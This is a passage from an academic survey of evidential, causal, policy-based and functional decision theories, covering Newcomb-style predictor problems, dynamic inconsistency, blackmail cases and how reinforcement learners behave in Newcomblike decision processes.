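Arif Ahmed and Huw Price replied in 2012 that Arntzenius averages over the wrong set of bets. An agent that has just heard "you will win" should consider only bettors who heard the same announcement, and among them, those who bet on the Red Sox make $2 and those who bet on the Yankees make $1. Causal decision theorists make a similar comparison in Newcomb's problem, between one-boxers and two-boxers who face the same box contents. The evidentialist's comparison has the advantage that the agent knows which announcement it heard, while the agent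 in Newcomb's problem doesn't know what the box holds.

This justifies the bet but not the whole sequence. Before the announcement, the evidential agent values a Yankees bet at $0.70 and knows it will bet on the Red Sox once the forecaster speaks, so it would pay the forecaster up to $1.40 a day to say nothing.

The comparison also has a problem on the causal side. CDT favours betting on the Yankees as long as their chance of winning is above two thirds. But if a causal agent is about to back the Yankees and hears that it will lose its bet, it can infer that the Red Sox will win, so it wants to switch. If it expected to switch, the same announcement would mean that the Yankees will win, and it would want to switch back. The average of $0.70 assumes an agent that disregards the announcement. Wells calls Arntzenius's argument ingenious but agrees with critics that it is subtly unsound.

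### A loss with equal opportunities

Wells wants a case without these defects. He accepts the causalist reply that one-boxers are rich because they face better boxes, and illustrates it with an observer who fills the opaque box for people with blue eyes. If blue-eyed people also tend to take one box, they will end up richer than everyone else, but their wealth won't show that they chose well. Average winnings are evidence of rationality only if the agents had equal opportunities.

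In his Newcomb Coin Toss, a fair coin settles the contents of a box. Heads puts a $6,000 cheque in it and tails a $4,000 invoice. The agent can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it, and the payment buys nothing extra. After the toss, a predictor forecasts whether the agent will pay and sets a light:

- If the box holds the cheque and the forecast is "free", the light is on.
- If the box holds the invoice and the forecast is "pay", the light is off.
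- In the other two cases, a second coin toss decides.

The agent may look at the light before choosing. If it prefers to choose without looking, it must pay a fee of $2,000.

Suppose the predictor is perfect and the light is on. If the agent pays for the box, the predictor must have forecast "pay". An invoice would then have meant that the light was off, so the box holds the cheque and the agent gains $3,000. If the agent takes the box for free, there is a one-in-three chance of the invoice, and the box is worth

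2/3 × 6,000 − 1/3 × 4,000 = $2,667.

The same reasoning with the light off gives the second column below.

| | Light on | Light off |
|---|---|---|
| Pay $3,000 for the box | $3,000 | −$3,667 |
| Take the box for free | $2,667 | −$4,000 |

An evidential agent that looks at the light will pay $3,000 for a box it could have taken for free, whatever the light shows. Before looking, it thinks paying would be a mistake, because a fair coin determined the contents and neither act is yet evidence about them. Taking the box for free gains $1,000 on average, while paying for it loses $2,000 on average. The agent can't rely on itself to take the box for free after looking, so it pays a $2,000 fee to avoid looking, takes the box for free and loses $1,000 on average. A causal agent looks at the light, ignores it, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 on average.

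The figures reverse for the same reason as in the baseball bets. The light is on for three quarters of the people who take the box for free and for a quarter of those who pay. But here the causal agent has a stable choice, because paying leaves it $3,000 poorer whatever is in the box. The coin also gives everyone the same chance of the cheque. Wells concludes that evidential agents are poorer in this game because they choose badly.

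The loss is as certain as the one causal agents suffer when they pay on Monday to avoid Tuesday's sale. If the agent already owned the sealed box, it could keep the box and pay nothing. Instead it would pay $2,000 to avoid seeing a light that would lead it to pay $3,000 for nothing.

At Wells's prices, the light has this effect only if the predictor is more than about 97% reliable. A lower price requires less reliability, so if the box cost $200 instead of $3,000, a 55% reliable predictor would be enough, and an evidential agent would pay up to $200 not to look.

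Evidentialists might say that the agent loses only because it can't bind itself to look and then take the free box. Wells replies that causal agents can't bind themselves either and still do better. Meacham's narrower defence excuses a bad result if no theory could avoid it without binding, but it doesn't apply here because causal agents do better without binding. Wells adds that an evidential agent would, by its own standards, make itself follow CDT throughout this game if it could.

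### Is the comparison fair?

In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb’s Problem and Elsewhere* (2020), Ahmed argues that Wells hasn't described a decision problem in which evidential agents do worse despite equal opportunities. He finds four possible decision problems in Wells's example, and says that evidential agents do at least as well as causal agents in each. As Weatherson summarises the underlying complaint, the two agents have different evidence at the first stage about what looking at the light would lead to, because one knows that it will later follow EDT and the other knows that it will later follow CDT.

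Wells himself gives the complaint some support. He says that looking and then taking the free box isn't an option for the evidential agent, because it doubts that it would carry this out. But only the theory it follows prevents the agent from taking the free box. An evidentialist who accepts this excuse must, to be consistent, also excuse the causal buyer who pays on Monday only because he knows what he will do on Tuesday. Weatherson makes a similar point about the single-choice problem, where one-boxers and two-boxers also have different beliefs about the box in front of them.

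He then describes a game that avoids Ahmed's objection. Only the agent sees whether a fair coin lands heads or tails. The agent says "up" or "down", and a demon guesses how the coin landed. Before the game, the demon forecasts almost perfectly what the agent would say after each result.

| | Demon guesses right | Demon guesses wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, agent says "up" | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, agent says "down" | 0 | 0 |
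| Tails, agent says "up" | 28 | 40 |
| Tails, agent says "down" | 44 | 0 |

After heads, every plausible theory recommends "up". After tails, the best choice depends on the forecast. If the demon expects "up" after both results, it learns nothing from hearing "up" and guesses at random. It also guesses at random if the agent surprises it with "down". "Up" is then worth 34 and "down" 22. If the demon expects "down" after tails, "up" convinces it that the coin landed heads and is worth 40, while "down" is worth 44.

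EDT recommends "down" because the forecast is almost certainly right, and a correct forecast yields 44 for "down" and 34 for "up". An evidential agent always reveals the coin and averages 42. Gallow's version of causal theory adds up each option's payoffs across the two forecasts and recommends "up", because 34 + 40 is more than 22 + 44. An agent that always says "up" keeps the demon uncertain and averages 127, mostly because it sometimes wins the 400.

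Both agents have the same beliefs when they see tails, so the difference in their winnings doesn't come from different evidence. Weatherson concludes that evidentialists can't coherently argue from average wealth, but not that EDT is false. If the prize were less than 60 instead of 400, evidential agents would do better, yet that prize is available only after heads, when the two theories agree. He thinks it would be strange for the size of that prize to determine what a rational agent should do after tails.

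### Does self-knowledge remove the problem?

All these losses depend on the agent's act giving it new evidence about the forecast. According to the "tickle" defence of EDT, a rational agent that knows its own mental states gets no such evidence. Suppose an agent feels a tickle in its little finger exactly when the million is in the box. Once it has noticed whether the tickle is there, its choice gives it no further evidence about the box, so EDT recommends two-boxing. In Eells's version of the defence, the agent's knowledge of its own beliefs and desires plays the same role as knowing whether the tickle is there.

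If this is right, the evidential agent takes M without hearing from Oliver and has no reason to keep him quiet. In Newcomb Coin Toss, paying for the box is no longer good news, so the agent looks at the light and takes the box for free. The baseball bets become as unstable for the evidential agent as for a causal agent.

The defence needs an account of how the agent gets to know its own mind while it deliberates. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, begins with a model by Brian Skyrms in which the agent becomes more confident of choosing whichever act currently has the higher evidential value. Call the difference between the probability of a full box given one-boxing and given two-boxing the gap. With the usual payoffs, one-boxing is better by

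1,000,000 × gap − 1,000,

so the agent leans toward one-boxing as long as the gap is above 0.001. In Skyrms's model, the gap shrinks to zero as the agent becomes certain of either act.

This doesn't reliably lead to two-boxing. For example, suppose the gap is 3.2x(1 − x), where x is the agent's probability of two-boxing. An undecided agent (x = 0.5) has a gap of 0.8, so it leans toward one-boxing and x falls. When x reaches about 0.03%, the gap is 0.001 and the two acts are equally good. If x fell further, two-boxing would look better and x would rise again. The agent therefore stays at this point, almost certain that it will one-box, although its act is still some evidence about what is in the box.

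Huttegger thinks that a rational agent wouldn't stop there, because it can still have more to learn about its own inclinations when the two acts have equal value. In his model, the gap keeps shrinking for as long as the agent deliberates, however confident it is of either act. An agent that reached the sticking point would continue to examine its reasons, so the gap would fall below 0.001 and two-boxing would become the better act. Deliberation may lead toward one-boxing for a while, but it always ends with the agent certain of taking both boxes.

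Lewis accepted the tickle defence for agents with complete self-knowledge, but objected that many people lack it. Huttegger answers that we should compare the best versions of the two theories. But he concedes that an agent may reasonably believe that the predictor knows more than the agent does about how the agent decides. He says that such an agent doesn't see itself as acting "with integrity", meaning purely on its beliefs, its desires and the decision rule it accepts, and it may end up one-boxing.

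Most of the examples are still possible under that limit. Gallow rules out a tickle by stipulating that his predictor is equally reliable however the agent deliberates. The payoffs also matter. With a million at stake, introspection has to reduce the gap from 0.8 to below 0.001 before EDT recommends two-boxing. Much less self-knowledge would be enough in Gallow's case, because L is worth taking only if it raises the probability of the better-stocked boxes by more than 10 percentage points.

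### What a record of past choices adds

An agent that can't see its own inclinations might infer them from its past acts. How much this helps depends on what the forecast is based on. If it is based on the agent's record, an agent that remembers that record and knows the predictor's method learns nothing more about the forecast from its current act. EDT then gives it no reason to avoid an act because of what the act would indicate about the forecast.

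With advance forecasts, the record is a weaker substitute for introspection. Suppose the agent from the two-disposition example, now disposed toward either L or M, faces Gallow's boxes repeatedly. The same psychologist makes the forecasts, every box stays shut until the end, and the agent counts only the current round's money. The gap is 0.8 in the first round, about 0.49 after the agent has taken L once, and 0.099 after it has taken L twice. L is worthwhile only if the gap is at least 0.1, so EDT recommends M in round three.

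But taking M makes the agent less sure of its disposition. The gap returns to 0.49, and EDT recommends L in round four, M in round five, and so on. The most the agent would pay to keep Oliver quiet is $70 in round one, about $39 in round two, nothing in round three and about $39 again in round four. An agent that knew its disposition by introspection would never pay. This agent also has to overlook that its regular alternation fits neither disposition.

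When Wells imagines his agents playing every month, he rules out this kind of learning by stipulating that they forget earlier rounds and always believe they are making a single decision. An evidential agent with a memory might stop losing money if the forecasts came from a lasting trait that its record revealed. It would keep losing money if each forecast matched that round's choice in some way that the record couldn't explain, as in Leslie's story of the 20,000 correct notes.

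### Inconsistency beyond the two theories

Gerard Rothfus has argued that evidential agents are hardly better than causal ones at keeping to their plans. He supported this with an example of Skyrms's in a talk called *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice*. His 2024 article of the same name extends the point to every theory that satisfies two attractive postulates. If he is right, dynamic inconsistency isn't a good reason to reject either evidential or causal decision theory in favor of the other.

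The examples suggest why the trouble is so widespread. In each, an act is evidence about a forecast that it doesn't influence. An agent that follows EDT considers this evidence when it chooses and may pay to avoid information, while an agent that follows CDT disregards the evidence until it has acted and may accept a sure loss.

One could deny, as Frank Ramsey did, that acts give such news to the agent performing them. The agent would then assign the same probability to the debt at both stages of Ahmed's Insurance. But this would imply that no predictor could know more about the agent's coming choice than the agent does. Huttegger's account avoids such a general claim, but it protects only agents that act with integrity.

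Evidentialists can also accept the inconsistency and borrow the causalists' defence of it. At the first stage of Newcomb Coin Toss, the agent doesn't control what it will do after seeing the light, so paying the fee is the best it can do. But anyone who defends EDT this way has to allow causal decision theorists the same defence of their own losses.

An agent could instead keep to the policy it judged best at the start. In the transparent-box problem, that means not taking $1,000 that it can see.

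## What changes if the agent evaluates policies instead of acts?

Some theories tell the agent to rank complete policies, find the best one, and do whatever it prescribes for the present situation. In the transparent-box problem, such an agent compares policies as they look before it sees the boxes. MacDermott and colleagues work out the averages for a 99% reliable predictor. Agents who would take both boxes leave with about $11,000. Agents who would take one box on seeing the million, and both boxes if the million is missing, average

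0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = $990,010.

Causal and evidential agents would both bind themselves to the second policy if they could do so before the forecast. But binding is a separate act that takes foresight, may cost money, and removes the option of taking both boxes. An agent that evaluates policies keeps that option but doesn't use it. It may first hear of the problem when it is already looking at the million, realise what it would have wanted to commit to, and take one box. The forum post *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* calls this "generalized precommitment".

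MacDermott and colleagues point out that to produce this result, the agent must evaluate policies instead of acts and also rank those policies by the beliefs it had before the observation. They call theories with both features "updateless". If the agent has seen the million and uses that knowledge to rank policies, the policy of taking both boxes still wins by $1,000.

### Conditioning on the next act or on the whole policy

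Everitt and colleagues define three sequential theories, none of which is updateless. In each, an agent with history h considers an act a. It then observes e, which carries a payoff u(e), and continues with its policy until the end of a fixed lifetime. The definitions differ only in the probability they give to e. With the next act as evidence, the value is

V(h, a) = Σ P(e | h, a) × [u(e) + V(h, a, e)].

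With the whole policy as evidence, it is

V(h, a) = Σ P(e | h, a, and later acts that fit the policy) × [u(e) + V(h, a, e)].

The causal version is

V(h, a) = Σ P(e | h, do(a)) × [u(e) + V(h, a, e)],

where do(a) means that something outside the agent has set the act. V(h, a, e) is the value of carrying on with the policy from there, and it is zero after the last round. Each theory recommends a policy whose every act has the highest value when its time comes.

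EDT splits into two theories, one that evaluates acts and one that evaluates policies, because later acts can be evidence about what happens next. If a hidden predisposition influences both the next observation and the agent's choice tomorrow, assuming that choice gives the agent evidence about the observation. CDT doesn't split, because setting an act by intervention gives no evidence about the predisposition, and a later act can't influence an earlier observation. Everitt and colleagues prove that the next observation has the same probability whether one intervenes on the next act alone or on all future acts.

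The difference appears when the agent can look into the opaque box before choosing. The box has a 50% prior probability of being full, and the predictor is 99% reliable.

| Policy | Next act as evidence | Whole policy as evidence | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look, then one-box | $500,000 | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Look, then two-box | $501,000 | $11,000 | $501,000 |
| Don't look, one-box | $990,000 | $990,000 | $500,000 |
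| Don't look, two-box | $11,000 | $11,000 | $501,000 |

Both evidential agents choose not to look, and then take one box. Evaluated as a whole policy, looking and then taking one box is just as good, but the agent can't rely on following it, because it would take both boxes once it had looked. The causal agent is indifferent to looking and takes both boxes.

The two evidential agents would pay different amounts to avoid looking. The decision to look is not evidence about what is in the box, so the agent that considers only its next act expects $501,000 if it looks and would pay up to $489,000 to avoid looking. The other agent already counts its later two-boxing as a sign that the box is empty, so it would pay up to $979,000. An observer would make the second estimate, and Wells's evidential agent reasoned the same way.

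In another variant, the agent can pay $300,000 before the prediction for a contract that fines it $2,000 if it two-boxes. Both evidential agents decline, since they will one-box anyway and expect $990,000. The causal agent expects $501,000 without the contract and $700,000 with it, so it signs and then one-boxes to avoid the fine.

The two evidential agents choose differently in a medical case. An agent has a 50% chance of carrying a parasite that will reduce its utility by 10 units. A doctor will remove the parasite for a fee of 4 units. An agent that doesn't see the doctor will certainly meet a kitten if it is healthy and has a 20% chance of meeting one if it is infected. Petting the kitten is worth 1 unit, but infected agents pet kittens 80% of the time and healthy ones 20%, so both evidential agents would leave the kitten alone.

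The agent that considers only its next act values skipping the doctor at −4.3 and pays the fee. The agent that conditions on its whole policy takes its future restraint as a sign of health, values skipping the doctor at −3.5, and stays home.

This second result depends on the model requiring an agent that meets no kitten to perform an idle act, which fits any given policy half the time. Without the idle act, the same formula gives −5.1 and the agent goes to the doctor, because an infected agent that meets no kitten never has a chance to break its policy. Conditioning on acts that happen to fit a policy therefore differs from conditioning on having the policy. An agent that could condition on a disposition to leave kittens alone would put its risk of infection at 20% and value skipping the doctor at −2.

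Both evidential versions drop the assumption that the present act is no evidence about the present forecast. The whole-policy version also treats acts in later rounds as evidence about the current round, so it makes fuller use of the fact that the trials are not independent. Both versions keep separability because they evaluate choices from the agent's current history onward.

### Policy-CDT

Oesterheld and Conitzer use "policy-CDT" for the idea that a causal agent should follow the policy it would have committed to earlier. They apply it to the Adversarial Offer with the opt-out, where a standard causal buyer pays 20 cents on Monday to avoid Tuesday's sale. Over the two days, the buyer has four possible policies: opt out, buy box 1, buy box 2, or buy nothing. Buying nothing is 20 cents better than opting out whatever the seller forecast, so a policy-CDT buyer never opts out and avoids the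 certain loss.

But if he ranks the policies on Monday, the forecast is already fixed, so he will still buy a box on Tuesday and lose 25 cents on average. The causal agent that Everitt and colleagues define does the same, because their formula already evaluates later acts by intervention.

Buying nothing is the best policy when judged from before Sunday, because a commitment to buy a particular box would lead the seller to leave that box empty three times in four. Policy-CDT therefore avoids the average loss only if the agent evaluates policies from a time before the forecast.

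Oesterheld and Conitzer consider having the agent choose its policy just before the first decision in the problem, and test the idea with an example. On Thursday, the agent decides whether to eat a peppermint. On Friday, a predictor scans the agent's brain, and on Saturday the agent faces Newcomb's problem, with a forecast based only on the scan. On Thursday, the agent may think the scan and Newcomb's problem are very unlikely to happen. Even so, a commitment to one-box would cost nothing if they didn't happen and would be worth far more than $1,000 if they did. So under policy-CDT, the agent should one-box on Saturday.

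Without the peppermint, the agent's first decision is on Saturday, after the scan, and policy-CDT recommends two-boxing. The earlier decision about the peppermint therefore changes what policy-CDT recommends with a million dollars at stake, even though the boxes, the scan and the agent's beliefs on Saturday can all be the same in both cases. Oesterheld and Conitzer think causal decision theorists may find this unacceptable. It is a failure of separability, since the recommendation depends on a choice point that the agent has already passed.

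In one variant, the buyer's wife makes Monday's choice, which raises the question of whose decisions count. The couple share a bank account, have the same beliefs and follow the same theory. If that theory is standard CDT, she pays the 20 cents. Oesterheld and Conitzer are unsure what policy-CDT implies here. If the husband evaluates policies only from the time of his own first decision, on Tuesday, he will buy a box. A wife who expects this still has reason to pay.

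### From which moment should the agent judge?

The peppermint causes the damage by changing the moment from which the agent ranks its policies. Earlier theories of this kind face the same difficulty. David Gauthier argues that a disposition to choose is rational if no other would lead the agent to expect more utility, and that acts which follow from a rational disposition are rational too. Greene restates this as a rule that the agent should perform an act if it is part of a plan that was best to follow at some earlier time. In Newcomb's problem, this rule favours one-boxing if the earlier time is before the prediction and two-boxing if it is after, and Gauthier doesn't specify which.

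Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice ties the moment to something the agent actually did. The agent resolves to follow the plan it recognises as best, and later does so even if another act then looks better. Unlike a contract, the resolution leaves every option open. An agent that learns of the scan on Thursday and resolves to one-box should one-box on Saturday. If it hears about the boxes only on Saturday, it has made no resolution and should two-box, whether or not it ever decided about a peppermint. This removes the odd result, but Greene objects that it also leaves the agent poor in the standard problem, where people usually assume the agent had no warning.

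Meacham replaces the actual resolution with a hypothetical one. In his cohesive decision theory, the agent follows the comprehensive strategy that it would have chosen for itself by its initial probabilities P₀, before it had any evidence. A strategy assigns an act to every decision problem the agent might face, and its value is

Σ P₀(w, given the strategy) × u(w),

summed over possible worlds w. Meacham leaves open whether "given" should have a causal or an evidential sense. The peppermint makes no difference now, because the starting point is the same with or without it.

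Greene finds a new problem in the causal version. Suppose the predictor makes its forecast at noon on July 1, 2017. An agent without any evidence doesn't know what day it is. If it is before the forecast, a one-boxing strategy can influence what the predictor does. If it is after, the strategy can't influence the forecast and costs the agent $1,000. With a near-perfect predictor and the usual amounts, one-boxing is the better strategy only if the agent assigns more than a 0.1% chance to being before the forecast. Nobody seems to know how an agent without evidence should estimate that chance. In the evidential version the date doesn't matter, but the agent would also refuse harmless pleasures that are merely signs of disease, like petting the kitten.

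Some predictors get their information before the agent can adopt any policy, for example by reading the agent's genes. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* notes that the causally best policy may then still be to two-box. One could imagine the agent choosing its own genes before birth, but few people would call that a choice open to the agent.

### Functional and updateless decision theory

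In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) avoid the question of timing. An agent using functional decision theory (FDT) treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. Two calculators of the same model show the same answer to a sum, though neither influences the other. Similarly, a predictor who has worked out the function's output will have the same answer as the agent. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* summarises a similar forerunner of FDT, in which the agent chooses as though it controlled a logical output.

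MacDermott and colleagues place FDT among three updateless theories. Each ranks decision rules d without conditioning on what the agent has observed:

- Updateless EDT uses E[U | rule = d], the expected utility given that the agent has the rule.
- Updateless CDT uses E[U | do(rule = d)] in an ordinary causal graph. They treat it as the same theory as policy-CDT.
- FDT uses E[U | do(rule = d)] in a graph whose arrows also represent logical dependence.

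Updateless CDT, updateless EDT and FDT all recommend one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, with opaque or transparent boxes, as long as the forecast depends on the agent's rule. Their recommendations differ when an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against a twin with the same source code. Updateless CDT recommends defecting because, in the ordinary causal graph, changing the agent's rule doesn't change the twin's. FDT recommends cooperating because it treats both rules as results of one computation. Updateless EDT also recommends cooperating, because the agent's rule is evidence about the twin's.

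Updateless CDT no longer needs a starting date if the agent imagines an intervention on its decision rule. In the corresponding experiment, the experimenter assigns decision rules to randomly chosen people and lets the predictor respond, whereas a test of CDT would assign them acts.

How much it matters whether the agent evaluates policies or acts depends on what the predictor bases its forecasts on. Against a predictor that copies the agent's last choice for ten rounds, every theory in this section recommends one-boxing nine times and then two-boxing. This predictor uses only the record of past choices, so a policy can influence it only through the acts it produces. But if a predictor reads the agent's policy before round one and forecasts all ten choices correctly, a policy of always one-boxing earns $10,000,000, compared with $10,000 for always two-boxing. To follow the better policy,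 the agent has to leave $1,000 behind even in round ten, when it has no later forecast to influence.

Advance forecasts are harder to classify. A psychologist who predicts the agent by following its reasoning is in effect computing the same function, so FDT recommends one-boxing. If she relies on a statistical link between the agent's age and its choices, her forecast doesn't depend on the function's output, and FDT seems to recommend two-boxing, as CDT does. Neal makes a similar point about a lesion that influences which decision rule people use. He expects FDT to recommend smoking in that case, because other people's decisions are irrelevant to the smoker even if they share the smoker's decision function. He also argues that, in his concrete version of Newcomb's problem, the objection that causal agents end up poor would apply equally to FDT.

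| Theory | Record-based forecast (copies the last choice) | Advance forecast | Policy-based forecast | Assumption given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy-CDT | One-box until the last round | One-box if judged from a time when the policy could still influence the forecast | One-box if judged from before the predictor reads the policy | Separability |
| Resolute choice | One-box until the last round | One-box only after a resolution made before the forecast | The same | Separability, once the agent has made a resolution |
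| Updateless EDT | One-box until the last round | One-box if the policy is good enough evidence about the forecast | One-box | Separability, and the assumption that the agent's choice is no evidence about the forecast |
| FDT | One-box until the last round | One-box if the forecaster reproduces the agent's reasoning | One-box | Separability, and the independence of the forecast from the present decision, in a logical sense |

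Under FDT, the present act still has no ordinary causal effect on the present forecast. The theory adds another kind of dependence, but nobody has fully explained how it works. MacDermott and colleagues say we can't yet describe, even in principle, how an agent would find out what depends logically on its decision. They suggest updateless EDT as an adequate substitute because it needs only ordinary probabilities.

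Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, explains why the gap is serious. If the function returns "two boxes", the agent has to suppose that it returns "one box". That is a mathematical falsehood, from which anything follows, including impossible claims about what the opaque box contains. Schwarz asks why the agent doesn't instead suppose that it is the kind of agent who takes one box in this situation, which might be false but isn't impossible. This change would bring FDT much closer to a disposition-based theory.

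### Choosing an act that is known to be worse

The most common objection to all these theories is that they can require an act that the agent knows to be worse. In the transparent-box problem, the agent leaves $1,000 behind, although taking it would have no bad effects. In Schwarz's example, you have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, and nobody will ever blackmail you again. According to Schwarz, FDT tells you to refuse, because people who would refuse rarely receive such threats. He thinks this advice is insane, since you have already received the threat.

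Which policy is better depends more on the numbers than his example suggests. Suppose the blackmailer demands $1, threatens only people she expects to pay, and is right 99% of the time about payers and refusers alike. If ruin costs $1,000,000, a policy of paying costs 99 cents on average and a policy of refusing costs $10,000. An agent that evaluates policies would therefore pay. Refusing is the better policy only if she wrongly threatens fewer than about one refuser in a million.

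Larger demands make the conflict more realistic. If she asks for $100 and exposure would cost $1,000, refusing is the better policy whenever her error rate is below one in eleven. If she threatens an agent with this policy by mistake, it must lose $1,000 when it could have paid $100. Refusing costs less on average only because the average includes the cases where she makes no threat.

According to Greene, Gauthier later compromised and held that an agent should carry out a plan only if doing so leaves it better off than if it had never adopted the plan. Taking one box after seeing the million usually passes this test, because without the plan the box would probably have been empty. Refusing a blackmailer fails it when refusal means ruin, so the agent pays. But a good predictor will foresee the payment and make the threat.

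Greene argues for judging policies by their overall success. He compares decision theory to an experiment in which we must first choose what to vary. If we vary the act and hold the contents of the boxes fixed, people who take both boxes earn $1,000 more. If we vary the decision theory that people follow and let the predictor respond, those whose theory recommends taking one box earn far more. He thinks the second experiment is the right test of rationality, because it would be odd if being more rational made one agent poorer than another with the same abilities, equally accurate beliefs and equal luck.

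On his account, the experiment starts when the agent can adopt a decision theory. If the predictor made its forecast before the agent was born, the experiment tests whatever process produced the agent, not the agent's own rationality. The argument from success therefore supports one-boxing when forecasts respond to how the agent decides, but not when they are based on the agent's genes.

Schwarz grants that an engineer building an agent to succeed should consider which problems it would face as well as how it would handle them. But he points out that this need not favour FDT, since somebody might offer worse options to agents who follow it. Greene excludes rewards and punishments for following a particular theory, just as a trial of a flu treatment would exclude a poisoner who targets the patients receiving it.

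Schwarz argues the point further with a problem called Newcomb's Revenge, in which a demon gives a million to agents it believes have a two-boxing disposition. He thinks this looks completely analogous to the original problem. If the demon is predicting the agent's choice in this same problem, an agent that evaluates policies can two-box and collect the million. The case is difficult for such an agent only if the demon rewards a disposition to two-box in some *other* problem, where one-boxing would earn more.

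Schwarz also thinks the engineer could more simply change what the agent cares about. A causal agent with enough pride would rather be ruined than pay a blackmailer, so a blackmailer who can predict its choice would leave it alone. This works for blackmail, but Schwarz accepts that the agent would still two-box in Newcomb's problem, which he thinks practically never arises.

His last case counts against FDT in particular. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, and has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man might never have existed, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So FDT tells him to have children, though his choice can't affect whether he was born. Policy-CDT doesn't give this advice, because no policy he could adopt would have influenced his father.

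## What happens when the agent must learn how the predictor works?

An agent that doesn't know the forecasting rule can still try both options many times and observe the rewards. Reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, studies programs that improve their choices this way. Whether such a program learns to one-box depends partly on what information the forecast is based on, as it does for agents that know the rule, and partly on how the program attributes rewards to its actions.

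### Three predictors and a simple learner

Consider a learner that one-boxes with probability p and plays for the usual $1,000 and $1,000,000. It keeps p fixed for a long batch of rounds and averages the rewards from each act. Then it shifts p slightly toward the act with the higher average and starts another batch. It always leaves some chance of choosing each act.

Suppose the forecast matches the learner's actual act 99% of the time, even when the learner is only experimenting. One-boxing then averages $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000, whatever p is. The learner therefore raises p after every batch and eventually one-boxes almost always.

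Now suppose the predictor reads p, the learner's probability of one-boxing, and forecasts one-boxing with that probability using its own random draw, as in Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem. At every p, two-boxing earns $1,000 more on average than one-boxing, so the learner lowers p after every batch. Each reduction looks like an improvement, but lowering p from 90% to 80% costs about $100,000 a round. The learner drifts toward two-boxing and ends up with little more than $1,000 a round. If it always kept p at 1% or more, it would average at least $10,990 a round.

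The drift can take a long time to appear. Over N rounds with p fixed, random variation in the box contents gives the difference between the two averages a standard error of $1,000,000/√N. This error takes a million rounds to fall to $1,000, the difference the learner is trying to detect. With the prizes of 10 and 5 that Bell and colleagues use, the error falls to 5 after four rounds.

The third predictor forecasts that the learner will repeat its previous act. An agent that knew this would one-box in every round but the final one, but a learner that counts only the current reward won't discover why it should. While p is fixed, the previous act is an independent draw from the learner's policy, so the average rewards are the same as with the predictor that reads p. The learner again drifts to two-boxing.

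If the learner adds the next round's reward to each average, one-boxing comes out $999,000 ahead. Q-learning, a standard method, instead values an act at its immediate reward plus a discount factor times the learner's estimate of the best it can do from the resulting state. A Q-learner that remembers its last act can tell a state with a full box from one with an empty box, and it learns to one-box whenever the discount factor exceeds 0.001. Without this memory, it has only one state, so its estimate of the future is the same after either act and it learns to two-box whatever its discount factor.

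| Forecast | Rewards the learner credits to an act | Apparent advantage of one-boxing | Approximate earnings per round in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the actual act 99% of the time | Current round | $979,000 | $990,000 |
| Independent draw from the policy | Current round | −$1,000 | $1,000 |
| Copies the last act | Current round | −$1,000 | $1,000 |
| Copies the last act | Current and next round | $999,000 | $1,000,000 |

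*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) makes a similar point about repeated social dilemmas. A program without memory can sustain only the single-round equilibrium, but one bit of memory can be enough for cooperation. Two runs of the same algorithm, one with memory and one without, can therefore support opposite conclusions about whether learners cooperate.

### Estimates that change what they measure

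A learner uses the average reward from each act to forecast that act's future reward, and acting on these forecasts can make them wrong. Bell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that decides at random each day whether to drive carefully or aggressively. Other drivers don't know which style it is using, so they treat it the same either way. Careful driving may do better in this trial because the reduction in accidents outweighs the longer journeys.

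If a manufacturer then sells thousands of careful cars, other drivers learn that these cars give way and start cutting them off. Journeys become much longer, and some of the safety benefit disappears. The trial correctly measured the effect of driving carefully on one day, but not the effect of being known to drive carefully. Similarly, someone who would enjoy a cat video may skip it because she knows that watching it will fill her recommendations with more.

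Bell and colleagues call these problems Newcomblike decision processes. They study learners that estimate the value of each act and come to prefer the acts with the highest estimates. Their main theorem assumes that in the long run the learner takes only acts it estimates to be best, and that if its policy converges, its estimates become accurate for that policy. Under these assumptions, any policy the learner converges to must be ratifiable, which here means that every act the agent might take under the policy has the highest expected reward for an agent following that policy.

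The proof is that if the learner settled on a policy that sometimes took an inferior act, it would eventually estimate that the act was inferior and take it less often. In Newcomb's problem with a predictor that reads p, two-boxing is the only ratifiable policy, so no learner that meets these conditions can converge to one-boxing.

A learner that stops trying two-boxing may never find out that it pays $1,000 more, so it can settle on one-boxing. Bell and colleagues prove that even without continued exploration, all the acts a learner keeps taking must have equal value under its final policy. Always one-boxing satisfies this weaker condition because it involves only one act.

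In some problems the best policy fails even the weaker condition. Suppose a learner takes act A with probability p and act B otherwise. B gives a reward of −100(p − ½)², and A always gives 1 more than B. The best policy takes A 50.5% of the time and averages about 0.5. But because A gives more than B at every p, a learner that keeps exploring can settle only on always taking A, which gives −24.

A ratifiable policy can also be the best one, as in rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who knows the learner's probabilities. The best policy there is to play each move with probability one third, and some of these learners find it.

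### Learners that never settle

Bell and colleagues show that a ratifiable policy exists whenever rewards and transitions vary continuously with the agent's policy, but a learner may be unable to reach it. For example, when an agent must choose between Aleppo and Damascus and Death has predicted its policy, the only ratifiable policy is to pick each city half the time. The common ε-greedy learner takes the act with the highest estimated value except for occasional random trials. It never mixes the cities evenly, so its policy can't converge.

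A softmax learner can mix, because it gives each act a probability that rises smoothly with its estimated value. The programmer lowers a "temperature" setting over time, which makes the learner favour the better act more strongly. Bell and colleagues tested such learners on a version of the two-city problem in which meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0, while escaping is still worth 10. The best policy, which is also the only ratifiable one, is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time. In thousands of simulated runs of 5,000 rounds each, the learners reliably found this policy if the temperature fell slowly enough.

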